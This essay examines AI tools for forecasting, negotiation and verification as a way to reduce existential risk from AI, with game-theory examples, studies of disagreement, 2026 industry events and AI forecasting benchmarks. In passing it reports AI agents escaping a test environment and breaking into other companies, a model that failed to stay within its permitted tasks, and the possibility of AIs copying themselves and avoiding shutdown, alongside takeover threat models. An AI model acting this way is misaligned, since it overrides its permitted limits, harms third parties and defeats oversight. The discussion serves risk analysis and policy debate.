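# AI tools for coordination and collective judgement as a priority in reducing AI risk

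## What the proposal is and why its supporters make it

AI systems can help people forecast events, check claims, deliberate in groups, negotiate, and verify that others keep their agreements. Some researchers and funders want to speed up the development of such tools to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future, for instance to AI systems that take power against people's wishes. They believe that if AI causes such a catastrophe, it will probably be because governments, companies and publics misjudged the danger or failed to act together against it. If they are right, tools for better judgement and cooperation would reduce the risk, perhaps by more than further research on the safety of AI systems themselves.

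### Five kinds of tool

A forecasting tool estimates the probability of a future event. Someone planning a wedding abroad might ask whether airport staff will strike that week and get back 12%, with reasons. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a version as easy to use as a search engine. Its answers would be as accurate as those of a superforecaster, someone who has ranked among the most accurate forecasters in large tournaments.

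Claim-checking tools trace a statement to its origin or rate the track record of whoever made it. A reader could click on a startling figure about vaccines in a news story and see the original study, with a warning if the story misreports it. Deliberation tools help a group find out what its members can agree on. For example, a residents' association deciding how three hundred flats should share one car park could collect a paragraph from everybody and have the software draft a rule that most would accept.

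In negotiation, each side can give a neutral system information it would not share with the other. A house buyer enters the most he would pay, the seller enters the least she would take, and the system reports only whether a deal is possible and at what price. Verification tools check whether a condition is met without revealing the underlying records. For example, a landlord can learn that an applicant earns enough for the rent without any person reading the applicant's bank statements.

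In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt imagine tools for reducing AI risk, such as negotiation systems that help AI companies and states find alternatives to racing each other. They also imagine automated arms inspection that rival states would accept because the system could not leak their secrets.

### The terms of the debate

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Technical alignment researchers look for methods of doing this and for ways to test whether those methods worked.

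A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone involved than one they could have reached by acting together. For example, two companies may both prefer that they each spend an extra year on safety tests, but neither does because each expects the other to skip them.

Collective epistemics is how well a society finds out what is true and gets that knowledge to the people who make decisions. It can be poor even in a country with many good scientists. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi gives the example of institutions that ignored climate scientists for decades and then responded badly to early warnings about COVID-19.

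Civilizational inadequacy is the view that existing institutions predictably fail to do what most people would want, even when the means exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, developed it in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. In one of his cases, American infants who could not digest food received a soybean-based intravenous formula that damaged their livers, years after doctors had evidence for a safer one based on fish oil. He traces such failures to decision-makers who gain nothing from a better result, to experts who cannot prove to the decision-makers that they know better, and to arrangements that nobody can profitably abandon on their own. The tools address the second cause most directly and the third partly, but do much less about the first. The view also gives a reason to doubt the proposal, because institutions that predictably ignore good advice might ignore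 good software too.

### The argument in steps

Supporters differ in emphasis, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. Almost nobody wants a catastrophe from AI.
2. If one comes, it will therefore come through error or failed cooperation.
3. AI can make people much better at both judgement and cooperation.
4. Deliberate effort can bring such tools forward, relative to the dangerous capabilities they would help people handle.
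5. So people who want to reduce the risk should put serious effort into bringing them forward.

The first premise of *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* (2025), by the AI-risk researcher Raymond Douglas, is that basically nobody wants the world to end. He lists as an exception some people who would accept a substantial risk of misaligned AI if it brought medical breakthroughs soon enough to save their families or themselves. This exception weakens the premise somewhat. These people don't want a catastrophe either, but a more accurate forecast of the odds might not change their choice.

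The argument depends mostly on premise 2. On a broad reading, the premise is close to true by definition, since an outcome that nobody wanted must involve a mistake or a breakdown, but it doesn't settle whether anybody could have known better. A commenter on Douglas's post listed other routes to disaster: people might not understand something important soon enough, might think carelessly, or might know what a step would do and take it anyway out of ethical confusion. In the commenter's example, the first AI able to prove a famous open conjecture in mathematics would, by default, consume the Sun, and only firm understanding in advance would help. Douglas conceded that he had left out a good deal and that "epistemics" was a stretch as a name for all of it.

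For premise 3, supporters point to what software can do that human advisers cannot. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), notes that copying a capable system costs almost nothing, and that researchers can control exactly what information an AI has seen, so they can run repeatable experiments on which ways of reasoning reach the truth. But another of Douglas's readers remarked that a person in 1980, told about both the internet and today's language models, would have expected the internet to do more than the models to help people make sensible collective decisions, and in practice it was not great at this. Douglas agreed that current models will, by default, make matters both better and worse. He hopes for a better result this time because few people control AI, because the heads of AI companies are somewhat worried about extinction, and because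 it may be enough to inform a small number of powerful decision-makers.

Supporters defend only a modest form of premise 4. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine bringing an important application forward by decades. The gain might be weeks or months for tools with an obvious market, and perhaps years for neglected ones. They argue that even weeks or months could matter, because a protective capability could then arrive before the dangerous one it counters. Qureshi gives the mRNA vaccines as an example of a long delay. Scientists had proved the underlying technology by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines did not arrive until late 2020.

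Even if all four premises hold, they show only that the work is worth doing. To show that it deserves priority, supporters need to compare it with other uses of the same people's time. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make three arguments for giving it priority. A team can build a tool without anyone's permission, whereas slowing a dangerous technology usually takes wide agreement. Builders can work in parallel, while people in politics compete to use the same few means of influence. And as AI systems do more of the world's thinking, people who help direct them will influence far more work than they could do themselves.

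### How the idea developed

The oldest part of the proposal concerns the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the principle of differential technological development in a 2002 paper on extinction scenarios. He argued that preventing a technology with large commercial potential is probably hopeless, but that people can still try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the principle a popular form in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called his position d/acc, a play on "accelerationist", in which the d can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. The defensive technologies he described already included some for judgement, such as the notes that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts.

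Finnveden supplied the reason for putting judgement near the centre. He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", a tennis term for mistakes a player makes without pressure from the opponent. He argues that the vast majority of powerful people don't want AI to take over, but many of them underestimate the danger. If he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it, his probability of a takeover would more than halve. He says the same of extinction in general, without giving a figure, and strongly suspects that the powerful could stop the few who do want it.

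This is one person's estimate, and it assumes that people already have accurate beliefs about AI risk. A tool that only makes accurate beliefs available would not fully meet that condition. Finnveden himself calls the case for lasting influence less solid than the case for importance. He thinks political and self-serving pressures distort beliefs today and will persist even when better analysis is easy to get. But he also expects judgement to reinforce itself, since people who reason badly struggle to recognise which methods would help them reason better. He sees an advantage in starting early because people may back a powerful new method while they still assume it will confirm what they believe, and oppose it once they learn that it won't.

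Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt turned this into a call for people to change what they work on, and added cooperation alongside judgement. Douglas went furthest, proposing that above some threshold of collective reasoning, coordination and institutional steering, humanity could largely eliminate the existential risks it creates for itself and put off the alignment problem for as long as necessary. He admitted that the threshold might be high. A dictatorship or a misaligned AI could easily make a society coherent enough not to destroy itself, so the hard part is keeping the society committed to anything good in the process. When a reader objected that improving a society's judgement never ends, Douglas settled for a weaker goal, a tipping point past which people can keep solving problems as they arise.

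### How much priority they claim

The most quoted figure comes from Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, who think that perhaps around 30% of the people in the existential-risk field should focus on accelerating such applications today. They add that by the time the applications are a big deal, it could easily make sense for more than half to work on related projects. They give reasons for starting early, chiefly the speed of AI progress, but no calculation for either number.

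The 30% covers more than the five kinds of tool. Their list also includes systems that automate alignment research, strengthen information security or watch for new pathogens, so the share they want working on forecasting, negotiation and the rest is smaller. Douglas makes a narrower but bolder claim. He says a massive increase in collective reasoning and coordination should plausibly be a core strategy, potentially with higher priority than technical alignment.

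Qureshi asks for much less, perhaps a few hundred thoughtful and entrepreneurial people. 80,000 Hours places the work below its top priorities because the field is immature, offers few jobs, and could produce harmful projects. Qureshi says she may be underrating it. These writers' agreement on the basic case is weaker evidence than the number of publications would suggest, because they did not reach their views independently. Qureshi's profile draws extensively on the Forethought article, and Finnveden and Douglas both appear in the acknowledgements of Forethought's 2026 sketches.

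### Who pays for the tools and who builds them

Qureshi finds only a handful of projects that build tools of this kind, while billions go to making AI more capable in general. The funder most closely associated with these projects is the Future of Life Foundation, which in 2025 ran the *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, a twelve-week programme with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for people starting pilot projects. The foundation advertised the programme as possibly decisive in averting existential risk. Several of the pilot projects have continued, some with the foundation's support, but a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter left it unclear whether there would be more fellowships.

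In mid-2026 the foundation (FLF) offered about $200,000 in prizes for methods of using AI to build reliable, reusable bodies of knowledge. It set entrants three test questions: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes, and whether eggs are good for people. The first question shows why people would want help, because six independent statistical analyses of the same evidence gave answers that spanned 23 orders of magnitude. FLF wants what it calls a full epistemic stack, software that lets a reader trace any claim to its source and see what supports it. It expects to use the results in its own decisions about millions of dollars a year.

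Other funding is less narrowly targeted. Liron Shapira, in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, describes a 2026 round of $20 to $40 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn finances. Its list includes "collective intelligence enhancement" along with liability laws, off switches for AI systems and much else. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports a grant of C$300 million to a single non-profit that develops safer AI systems by technical means, which is several times the fund's whole round. Among companies, Qureshi singles out Elicit, an AI research assistant that grew out of Ought, a laboratory founded in 2019 to scale up good reasoning.

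### The case for alignment first

People who would put technical alignment research first can accept nearly all of the supporters' case. Even if the tools worked perfectly, so that every head of government and every AI company knew the true level of risk and had signed a verified agreement to go slowly, nobody would yet know how to build a system more capable than its makers that reliably does what they intend. Finding a method takes theory and experiment. Until someone finds one, even a wise society can only wait while the temptation to break the agreement grows. Meanwhile, some of the researchers who might have found it would have spent those years on forecasting software.

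Douglas would answer that the purpose of waiting is to buy time to solve alignment properly. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt count automated alignment research among the applications they want to speed up, which concedes a good part of the objection. The remaining dispute is about the five kinds of tool taken alone, and much of it depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is fairly easy, the remaining danger is that somebody careless skips it, and Finnveden's unforced errors make up most of the risk. If it is extremely hard, only a long pause would help, and a pause needs cooperation. The rival view is strongest between these cases, where a few more years of good research, unlike a few more years of good forecasts, would produce an alignment method.

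The proposal also faces questions, most of which its supporters have raised themselves. It is unclear whether the failures that matter come from missing information or whether well-informed rivals would fail in the same way, and how well the tools work when tested. A government that learned exactly how far behind its competitor was might slow down or speed up. The tools run on the same advancing models that create the danger, so they may arrive too late, and it is unclear whether anyone should trust an AI adviser before researchers have solved alignment. Officials may not use the tools, and if they do, the people with the most computing power could gain the most.

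## Which coordination failures better information could fix

Two AI companies may both prefer a joint pause and still race each other. This could happen for at least six reasons, and better information helps with some much more than others.

| Cause | What better information can do | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken beliefs about the risk | Show a company that racing is a bad bet for itself | People may weigh the same evidence differently |
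| Missing common knowledge | Let each side see that the other also wants to stop | Little, if neither side gains by cheating |
| Private information and a motive to misstate it | Replace a rival's word with evidence | The rival may refuse to show the evidence |
| Inability to commit | Expose cheating sooner | The temptation to cheat |
| Costs borne by outsiders | Tell outsiders what they stand to lose | Outsiders still need the power to act |
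| Real conflict of aims | Turn up compromises that nobody had noticed | Some aims leave little room for compromise |

### Two companies and a pause

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to pause work on more capable AI. In this invented example, each gets a payoff of 4 if both pause and 1 if both race. A company that pauses alone gets 0, because its rival takes the market. The outcome then depends on the payoff for racing while the other company pauses.

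Suppose two companies each choose whether to pause or race. Each gets 4 if both pause, 1 if both race, 3 if it races while its rival pauses, and 0 if it pauses alone. Each company therefore prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, the expected value of pausing is 4p and the expected value of racing is 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Pausing is better when p is above 50%. If each company puts p at 40%, both race, although both would rather have paused together.

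These companies lack common knowledge, meaning something that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. If each chief executive learned privately that the other wants to pause, neither would know that the other had learned the same, so each might still expect the other to race as a precaution. A public statement by both removes most of that doubt. The agreement then needs no policing, because a company that broke it would get a payoff of 3 instead of 4. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* makes the same point about coordination games in general.

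If racing alone is worth 5 instead, the expected value of racing is 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always 1 more than that of pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Learning the rival's intentions doesn't help, because even a company certain that its rival will pause does better by racing.

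The payoffs so far leave out the risk of catastrophe. Let r be the probability that racing ends in a catastrophe that leaves the company with nothing, so that every payoff from racing is multiplied by (1 − r). If the rival pauses, the payoff from racing is now 5(1 − r), which falls below the payoff of 4 from pausing once r passes 20%. Above that point, the second game has the same structure as the first, and assurance can work again. If both companies put r at 30%, each should pause if it thinks the other is at least 59% likely to pause. If they put r at 50%, that threshold falls to 25%.

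This is the best case for the tools, since a more accurate estimate of the danger removes a dilemma that no promise could have solved, provided both companies accept the estimate. If one puts r at 30% and the other at 5%, the second will race whatever the first does. The first expects this and gains nothing by pausing alone, so it races too, and the less worried company's estimate in effect decides what both do.

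### How far discussion brings beliefs together

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, tested whether long discussion could close a gap of this kind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the experiment, which brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

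For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

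The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap.

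The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers were due by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 candidate questions. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

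The camps disagreed about things a fact-checker can't look up. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outdo humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned group reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

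This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that laying out the arguments clearly will produce agreement on r. But it is one small study of people whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, on a question that nobody can check for decades. The sceptics also said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. Tools that report tests and incidents quickly and credibly may therefore do more than tools that map arguments.

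An honest estimate of r can also be only so precise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares AI risk to a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others may have one, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. If r were that uncertain, the 20% threshold in the example would fall inside the range, and two careful companies with the same information could choose differently.

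### Why well-informed rivals still fight

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, since fighting destroys things that both sides would rather keep. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and a war would cost each of them 20. Fighting is worth 30 to each side on average, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 30. These splits make up the bargaining range, which exists because war is costly.

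If each state thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, fighting looks worth 60 to both, and no split of 100 can give each of them 60. Accurate information would restore a range of splits that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that the two governments don't tell each other how strong they are because each has private information and a motive to misstate it. A weak state gets better terms by claiming to be strong, so a strong state's truthful claim has little credibility.

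Even a state that could prove its strength may choose not to. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country whose army is strong but has one weak point. Inspectors who confirmed the strength would also find the weak point, so the country keeps them out and war follows. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that software could solve this by revealing a secret only to a counterpart whose own software is committed to the agreed deal, but they add that current systems can't do this.

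Fearon's second mechanism is the inability to commit. A state that is growing stronger may promise to treat its neighbour well later, but nothing will force it to keep that promise, so the neighbour may decide to fight while it still can. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment failure. Some researchers expect automated AI research to cause such a shift, giving the leader a large advantage within months. Even a perfect forecast of that advantage wouldn't reassure the country in second place, because the leader's promises would still not be binding.

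Fearon's third mechanism is an issue that can't be divided, but he finds it less convincing because the parties can usually pay each other or trade one issue against another. Rivals could share the profits from a very powerful AI and access to it, even though being first to build it looks indivisible. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests, for instance, that rival developers could build one joint system and divide the equity.

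Companies in the same country have an advantage over states because courts and regulators can enforce their agreements. But US law can also discourage cooperation. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that AI companies may avoid even beneficial cooperation on safety because they fear antitrust prosecution for colluding with competitors.

### Costs that fall on others

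Fearon left aside leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he thought such cases very important in practice. AI companies are in a partly similar position. Their executives would die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, but a smaller one might mostly harm people outside the companies.

The 20% threshold in the example counts only the company's own losses. Suppose a catastrophe would also cause losses of 100 for everyone else, and the company had to count those as its own. The payoff from racing against a rival that pauses would then be 5(1 − r) − 100r, which falls below 4 once r passes about 1%. Liability law or regulation could make a company count those losses. Information alone couldn't, though it could help the public see why to demand such laws. The public's interests are also mixed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows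 for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the share of the stock market that depends on expectations about AI at roughly 40%.

Counting everyone's losses could also make agreement on r less necessary. In the experiment, the median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 32%. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of such an event should lead to the same policy, because both are far too high.

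### When people want different things

Some supporters of the tools have raised the objection that people's aims conflict. One example is the people Douglas listed as an exception, who would risk a catastrophe for an early medical breakthrough. Others would rather see the world destroyed than see an enemy country win. A ruling party may block a fair reform because it correctly expects to lose power as a result. None of these people has overlooked a fact, so a tool that makes a proposal's consequences clearer may only show them sooner why they should resist it.

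The reply is that bargains usually remain possible. Most partisans act out of fear or loyalty, and people with opposed aims have often compromised. A pause can last one year or five, and governments could combine it with faster medical research that doesn't require the most dangerous systems. Even a government that prefers annihilation to defeat may prefer a shared victory to either. Fearon's doubts about indivisible issues support this reply. Still, someone whose mother is dying may refuse any delay, and the majority would then have to overrule them.

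People who agree that a deal is better than none can still disagree about which deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to two friends who want to go to a concert together, one preferring Bach and the other Stravinsky. In a pause, the leading company might want to freeze everyone where they are, while the others want time to catch up. The Center doubts that greater intelligence would solve this, since each side could defend its own idea of fairness. It sees an advantage in developers not yet knowing whom a rule will favour, because that gives them less reason to fight over it. A very good forecast could remove that advantage by showing them who would benefit.

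### What held the companies back in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. According to Axios, the incident shook OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a leading advocate of fast development. He said it had forced the company to pause training and that society might need time to adapt to new capabilities.

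A week later, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted and endorsed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and by September it had more than 1,300 signatures (Fortune, 2026).

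The letter mainly created common knowledge. A worried researcher could now see that the chief scientists of rival companies were worried too. By a rough count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. But the signatories agreed on less than it might appear, because people with very different values of r could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, objected that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity.

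On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* summarises the three steps he proposed. Outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would extend the arrangement to authoritarian states. Altman promised to match the first step, which a company can take on its own. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but proposed nothing specific.

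The second step ran into the legal problem that Felstead had described. Amodei wanted antitrust waivers so that companies could coordinate, but Altman replied that they could begin without an exemption or a new law, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. The investor David Sacks and others questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company that asks everyone to slow down may be sincere or may want to protect its lead, and outsiders can't tell which from the request. Independent evaluators would help because they could report evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word.

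Washington had already shown that it could restrain companies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another. State politicians wanted more restraint, and in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers behind three state laws called the recent incidents a warning shot. President Trump, by contrast, promised in late September never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The same week, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

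By then, the companies' main obstacle seems to have been their inability to commit. Their leaders had said publicly that the danger might require slowing down, and each knew that the others had said it. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training on their own while they investigated incidents, though both were reportedly still working on more powerful models. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a model that didn't reliably stay within its permitted tasks, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). So a company will sometimes stop alone to fix its own product, which means the payoff of 0 for pausing alone is too low for a short pause. But stopping briefly doesn't commit a company to a long pause.

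The reason for the US government's position is harder to identify. Officials may think r is low. They may expect China to keep going, a fear that Axios found among both policymakers and companies. Or they may value being ahead so much that they think the risk is worth taking. In the example, if the payoff from racing alone were 10 instead of 5, r would have to exceed 60% before pausing made sense. Public statements don't show which explanation is right. Better forecasts would help with the first and proof of what China is doing would help with the second, but neither would do much about the third.

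On 25 September, Washington announced a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue between the two countries, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel is a small step, but it could correct mistaken beliefs on both sides and build some common knowledge. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, had argued that democratic decisions need much more openness about AI development, but that ending an international race also requires a way for governments to verify that the other side is keeping its word.

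## How AI forecasting works and how good it is

Mistaken beliefs about the future are one cause of coordination failure, and forecasting tools could correct some of them. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now do about as well as the best people. Decisions about AI risk depend mostly on rarer and more distant events, and there is much less evidence of how well AI systems forecast those.

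### From a vague question to a probability

Some Silicon Valley philanthropists recently started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch about the project's chances. "Success" is too vague to forecast, so he asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. A good forecasting question names a measure, a threshold and a date, so that people can later agree on what happened. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes having software write the question too. The software would suggest several wordings and let the user choose, because each one leaves out part of what the user cares about.

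Next the system looks for base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. In this case, fifty years of work on a cold vaccine had failed, and even the COVID lockdowns had only modestly reduced one large family of cold viruses. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of studies by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, includes a survey of people who built AI forecasters for a 2025 tournament. Of the top 15 prizewinners, 40% said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of prizewinners.

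The system also searches for recent information. Within two minutes FutureSearch's software had started three helper agents and read 16 websites. Good systems search repeatedly and use each result to decide what to look up next. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes a system that keeps a running probability and a written summary of the evidence, and revises both after every search. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a skilled forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen writes that Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. He thinks an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

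The system then makes several estimates and combines them. If five runs give 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 30%, the median is 7%, and the 30% outlier has little effect. Combining estimates helps only if the runs make different mistakes, so some developers mix models from different companies.

The combined figure may still need calibrating. A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in five of the events she calls 20% likely happen. The usual correction, Platt scaling, converts each probability to odds, raises the odds to a power and multiplies them by a constant, with both numbers fitted to past questions. If earlier forecasts were too close to 50%, the power might be 1.5. With a constant of 1, an 80% forecast (odds of 4 to 1) then becomes 89% (8 to 1), and a 20% forecast becomes 11%.

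After five minutes, Alexander got an answer of 7%, with four reasons. One was that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so even a real halving might be impossible to prove. This is a useful warning about the question, but it also means the 7% combines the chance that colds halve with the chance that anyone can show it. Reasons also help make a forecast persuasive. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* argues that academics, journalists and executives often dismiss a number given without reasons. But a fluent explanation doesn't prove that the number came from those reasons, and it may lead readers to trust the forecast more than the forecaster's record justifies.

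### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a system puts the chance of an airport strike at 12% and no strike follows, it scores 0.12², or 0.0144. If the strike happens, it scores 0.88², or 0.7744. Testers average scores over many questions because 12% events do sometimes happen, so the score on one question is weak evidence of skill.

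Suppose the true probability is q and the forecaster says p. The expected score is then q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second part is the penalty for a wrong probability, and it is zero only if the forecaster says q. If q is 12%, a forecast of 12% scores 0.106 on average and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If strikes happen in 12% of weeks, someone who says 12% every week is perfectly calibrated but can't warn anyone about a particular week. The Brier score rewards both calibration and giving higher probabilities to the weeks when strikes happen.

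### Why tests on past questions mislead

To avoid waiting months for answers, testers often run a backtest, in which the system "forecasts" something that has already happened. But the answer can leak in through the model's training data, and telling the model to ignore that information doesn't work well. One study in the Metaculus review found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models only simulated ignorance. Search can also leak the answer, because an engine may give a page the wrong date, or an old article may show a newer headline in its margin.

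Phan and colleagues claimed in 2024 that their system had beaten the human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952 (lower is better). According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system won only after they recalibrated its forecasts with Platt scaling, which they hadn't done for the crowd's forecasts, and the result didn't hold up on other questions. The review takes a later system, AIA Forecaster, more seriously. It scored 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters, but its makers found leaked information in 1.65% of their search results, which could be enough to explain such a small lead.

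### The record against human forecasters

In 2024, Halawi and colleagues built one of the first complete AI forecasting pipelines, which searched for news and combined several estimates. Its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd on forecasting platforms on the same questions (lower is better).

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark avoids leaks by using only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, for example whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Software generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices, interest rates and armed conflicts. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that superforecasters beat the best models.

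Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026 the gap had probably closed. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put a system from the company Cassi AI slightly ahead on the platform questions, which call for more judgement about one-off events. In the overall comparison, the institute couldn't rule out equal accuracy between the superforecasters and Cassi's system (p = 0.41), or between the superforecasters and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. It called the results "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance".

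Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI has even matched superforecasters. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which people worked largely alone, although superforecasters normally do better by discussing questions and updating their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for the difficulty of different questions, but concedes that this adjustment grows less reliable with time, and it has planned a new human round. A reader of the institute's 2025 results pointed out a bias in the humans' favour, since their benchmark is the median of a crowd, which usually beats any one member.

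Both human and AI forecasters saw the platform's own probability before answering the platform questions. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by copying that probability. Copying scores 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores about 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, but 442 of the 527 entries did worse than the probability they had seen, and none did reliably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The benchmark's own simple models, which did not see the probability, scored 51.5. A high score on these questions may therefore mostly reflect other people's forecasting.

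Metaculus runs a cleaner contest on new questions, between a team of ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, a team that puts 60% on the right answer when the other puts 50% gains about 18 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question, and a negative average means that the professionals won.

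| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest gap between the professionals and the bots is tiny, and the result is too noisy to show which group is better. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot. The bot team's score also depended heavily on which bots were selected, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

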